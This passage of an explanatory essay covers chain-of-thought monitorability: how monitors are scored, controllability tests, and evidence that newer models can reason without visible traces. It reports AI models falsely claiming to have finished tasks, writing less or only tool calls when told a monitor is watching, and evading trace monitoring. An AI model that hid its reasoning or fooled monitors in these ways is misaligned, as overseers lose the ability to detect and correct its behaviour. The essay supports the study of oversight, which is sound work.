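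The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.25 for a monitor that flips a coin and zero for one that flags everything.

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 honest runs. It catches 90% of the cheating runs and correctly passes 90% of the honest ones, so its g-mean² is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the next model cheats in only ten of 1,000 runs and the monitor's two rates don't change, the score is still 0.81, although the share of correct flags drops from 50% to 8%. g-mean² is therefore suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but it is a poor guide to how many of the monitor's flags will be false alarms.

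For process evaluations, the researchers set TNR to 1 because a model can apply the right theorem and still get a wrong answer through an arithmetic error. The score is then how often the monitor recognises a valid route.

Interventions need a further adjustment. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options that a model can only guess at, so it picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks that option in 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of runs. The hint really caused 0.80/0.85, or 94%, of these answers. But a researcher sees only the two rates, 25% and 85%, and can conclude only that the hint caused at least

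(0.85 − 0.25) / 0.85 = 71%

of them. The monitor therefore gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags 71% of the hinted answers, and proportionally less if it flags fewer. The complete formula is

g-mean² = min(1, share flagged / 0.71) × √(TNR with hint × TNR without hint)

where "TNR with hint" covers the runs in which the model saw the hint and chose something else. If the monitor flags half of the hinted answers and correctly clears 80% of the other runs with the hint and 95% of the runs without it, the score is 0.71 × √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.62.

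Using the minimum overstates the monitor's sensitivity. In this example, a monitor that flags 71% of the hinted answers gets the maximum sensitivity score while missing at least a quarter of the answers that the hint caused. The gap closes when the model almost never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so open-ended questions work better than multiple choice.

Chance also distorts the score when an intervention has hardly any effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets and code and a new way of filtering out such cases. Another developer has adopted their method. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that using the same responses to select problems and compute the score would favour problems on which luck had exaggerated the effect, so the developer uses a separate batch for each step.

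A monitor could also pass the test by flagging every trace that mentions the hint and ends in the hinted answer. Guan and colleagues wrote cases in which a model does both but has another reason for its answer, and their monitor rarely flagged them. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a different safeguard, tracking g-mean² during reinforcement learning alongside a measure of how much the answer causally depends on the written draft. Anyone who already runs causal checks could do the same with little extra effort.

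### What OpenAI found in 2025

The first results were fairly encouraging. Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and found that it did much better when given only the trace than when given only the actions and final answer. Scores rose with the length of the trace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lowest among the models whose traces outsiders could read, but all the monitors were OpenAI models and may have been better at interpreting OpenAI's traces.

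Traces were less informative on tasks that take little thought. In one set of tasks, the tools were broken or essential information was missing, and the model could simply claim to have finished. The researchers found real cases of misbehaviour in these tasks that the trace didn't show. Falsely claiming to have finished needs no plan, so it is hardly any harder for the model to do without showing its reasoning.

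The researchers also tested whether the evaluations could detect damage to the traces. They rewarded one model for writing traces that made its later actions hard to predict. Its score fell sharply, at first because the traces became much shorter, and later because some consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised a second model for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking. Its score fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations and hardly changed on the rest, perhaps because the topics rarely came up in training. A developer who watches only the average could easily miss such a small loss. This is a reason for caution about the accidental grading cases, in which OpenAI relied partly on this score.

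Two large reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, showed no sign of lasting harm to monitorability. It rose early in both runs and then stayed mostly level, although it dropped for a while in the middle of the Codex Max run. Monitorability generally rose and fell with trace length.

### Paying for a longer trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment on model size. The researchers trained a family of models, varying the amount of computing used in pretraining (the initial stage of learning to predict text) by a factor of about 100. They trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared monitorability between models that were about equally capable.

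A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often solve nearly as many problems as a large model at low effort, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can stay in the activations. The smaller model uses more computation overall, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Baker and colleagues used the same term for what is lost by leaving traces out of the reward. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

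The extra cost of using a smaller model that writes longer traces is higher for anyone who also tests the steps. Suppose the smaller model costs a quarter as much per token as the larger one but writes four times as many steps. Its traces cost the same to produce, but resampling every step takes about 16 times as many tokens, so it costs about four times as much.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint, produces more text for the monitor with less compute. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, letting the monitor read the reasoning the model wrote before answering improved monitorability, especially for models that had originally reasoned only briefly. Giving it only the answers helped less.

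### Two proxies for losing the trace

The full set of evaluations requires a model to misbehave, or at least to change its behaviour, often enough to measure. Researchers therefore also track two abilities that would make traces less useful. The first is controllability, which is how well a model can shape its trace when instructed to. A model with a lot of control could keep a particular thought out of its trace. The second is the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and a model that is good at this can leave out the trace.

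OpenAI published its first controllability results in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding a relevant keyword or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of traces that comply.

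The 13 models did badly, with current frontier models complying between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher figure, 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much better control over final outputs, at 38% to 69%. One model told to avoid the word "XOR" used it, noted the mistake in its trace, and then used it four more times. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores by at most four percentage points.

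Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning and reinforcement learning reduced it. In OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open-weight model, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. OpenAI called these results reassuring but said nobody yet knew why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low.

It didn't stay low for long. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, gives these scores for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*:

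| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Control gets harder as a trace grows. In March, The Decoder reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on traces of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens, so that figure isn't comparable with those in the table. But all three models in the table wrote traces of similar length, and a rise from 1.7% to 60.9% is far too large to be noise.

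Astra also sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its trace. Some successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens. A step checker can test only the actions in such a run. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

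### Why the trend turned

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* traced the two proxies to different parts of training. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

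OpenAI measures pretraining by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model has to choose between. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. Lower perplexity means the model can work out more of what comes next before it writes anything. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that each improvement in perplexity reliably makes a model more able to work without written reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

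In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The encouraging measurements of 2025 therefore came from a period when this cause was barely changing. This reading depends on a graph whose shape may partly be an artefact, because OpenAI had little held-out text to measure on.

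According to a press report cited by draganover, Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of its layers repeatedly. If the report is right, information can pass through more layers before the model writes a token, which weakens the argument from Korbak and colleagues that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the trace.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March, but the two studies tested different models. The March result came from a single model with 7 billion parameters that had trained on mathematics. The new study covers OpenAI's own models from GPT-5 to Astra, and its finding is only that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The effect may depend on what the training rewards. A reward for correct sums gives a model no reason to keep following instructions about wording, so it may get worse at following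 them. Developers also train general-purpose agents to follow detailed instructions, and these agents may then follow instructions about their traces too. Length could also contribute. DeepSeek's mathematics training made traces much longer, which makes them harder to control, whereas a penalty on length makes them shorter and easier to control.

These explanations are guesses, so developers can't assume that reinforcement learning will keep controllability low. They should measure it before and after each stage of training. They should check training text from earlier models just as carefully, since a new model can pick up those models' controllability along with their habits.

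### How much the proxies can tell

OpenAI calls the two proxies imperfect. In some of its tests, according to the Russian business outlet Инк, models with more control over their traces were no better at evading a monitor. Leaving out the word "chromosome" on request also differs from hiding a plan that the model needs to act.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models, using six of the evaluations by Guan and colleagues. The relationship between the two depended on the evaluation and on whether the model had to add something, change its style or suppress something. A single controllability score therefore can't replace a direct test of monitorability.

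Good results on the proxies can also mislead. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but a monitor reading that reasoning still failed. Such a model could do badly at problems without a trace, which looks reassuring, even though its trace doesn't show which factors decided the answer. A causal check could be falsely reassuring in the same way, because it would find influential steps in the trace.

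### Forty minutes of work without a trace

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests frontier models before release. In the institute's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. It rates difficulty by the estimated time a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems that would take about six.

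This result is more worrying for step checks than the controllability figures, because nobody told the model to hide anything. Many routine decisions that an auditor might want to explain, such as rejecting a job application, presumably take a person less than 40 minutes. The result doesn't prove that Astra makes those decisions without its trace, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to judging people or planning several actions in sequence. But an auditor can no longer assume that the model needed the trace just because the problem was hard.

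AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. However, it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

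### What a falling score does to step checks

A lower score mainly weakens the conclusion that nothing is wrong because a check found nothing. If removing a step changes the answer, the step still influenced it, regardless of how much the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A trace that contains a plan to fake data is also still a good reason to investigate.

For a random sample, an auditor can quantify the loss by dividing the limit from the rule of three by the share of failures that the check catches. After 3,000 clean traces, the limit is about 0.11% if the check catches 90% of failures and 1% if it catches 10%, for the same amount of work. The auditor can estimate that share from the held-out evaluations, but should use the true positive rate from the evaluation closest to the failure in question instead of the overall average. The estimated share may still be too high, because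 cheating that researchers have provoked may be easier to spot than cheating that arises by itself.

Causal tests of single steps also become harder to interpret, because more steps will appear to have no effect when the model can reach the answer internally. Before spending $2,000 on resampling a trace, a tester should have the model answer the question 100 times without any trace, which costs very little. If the proportions of answers are very different from those with the trace, the trace matters and its steps are worth testing. The tester will learn almost nothing about how the model decided from a step that shows no effect if the proportions are about the same.

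Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Financial Express. Astra may well have behaved better, but some of the difference could be because its traces reveal less.

Long traces hold up best against these trends, but they are also the most expensive to test. Running causal checks on many traces is therefore cheapest when the traces are short, which is also when a model has the most control over what it writes and can most easily do without writing out its reasoning.

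Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or any labels. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged traces, it made the final answer depend more on the trace, which step checks require. But the method puts the trace back into the reward, which OpenAI tries to avoid, and a trace could score well by stating the output without giving the real reason for it. A developer using the method would need evaluations that test whether the trace gives the real reason, such as those with hints, and would have to keep them out of training.
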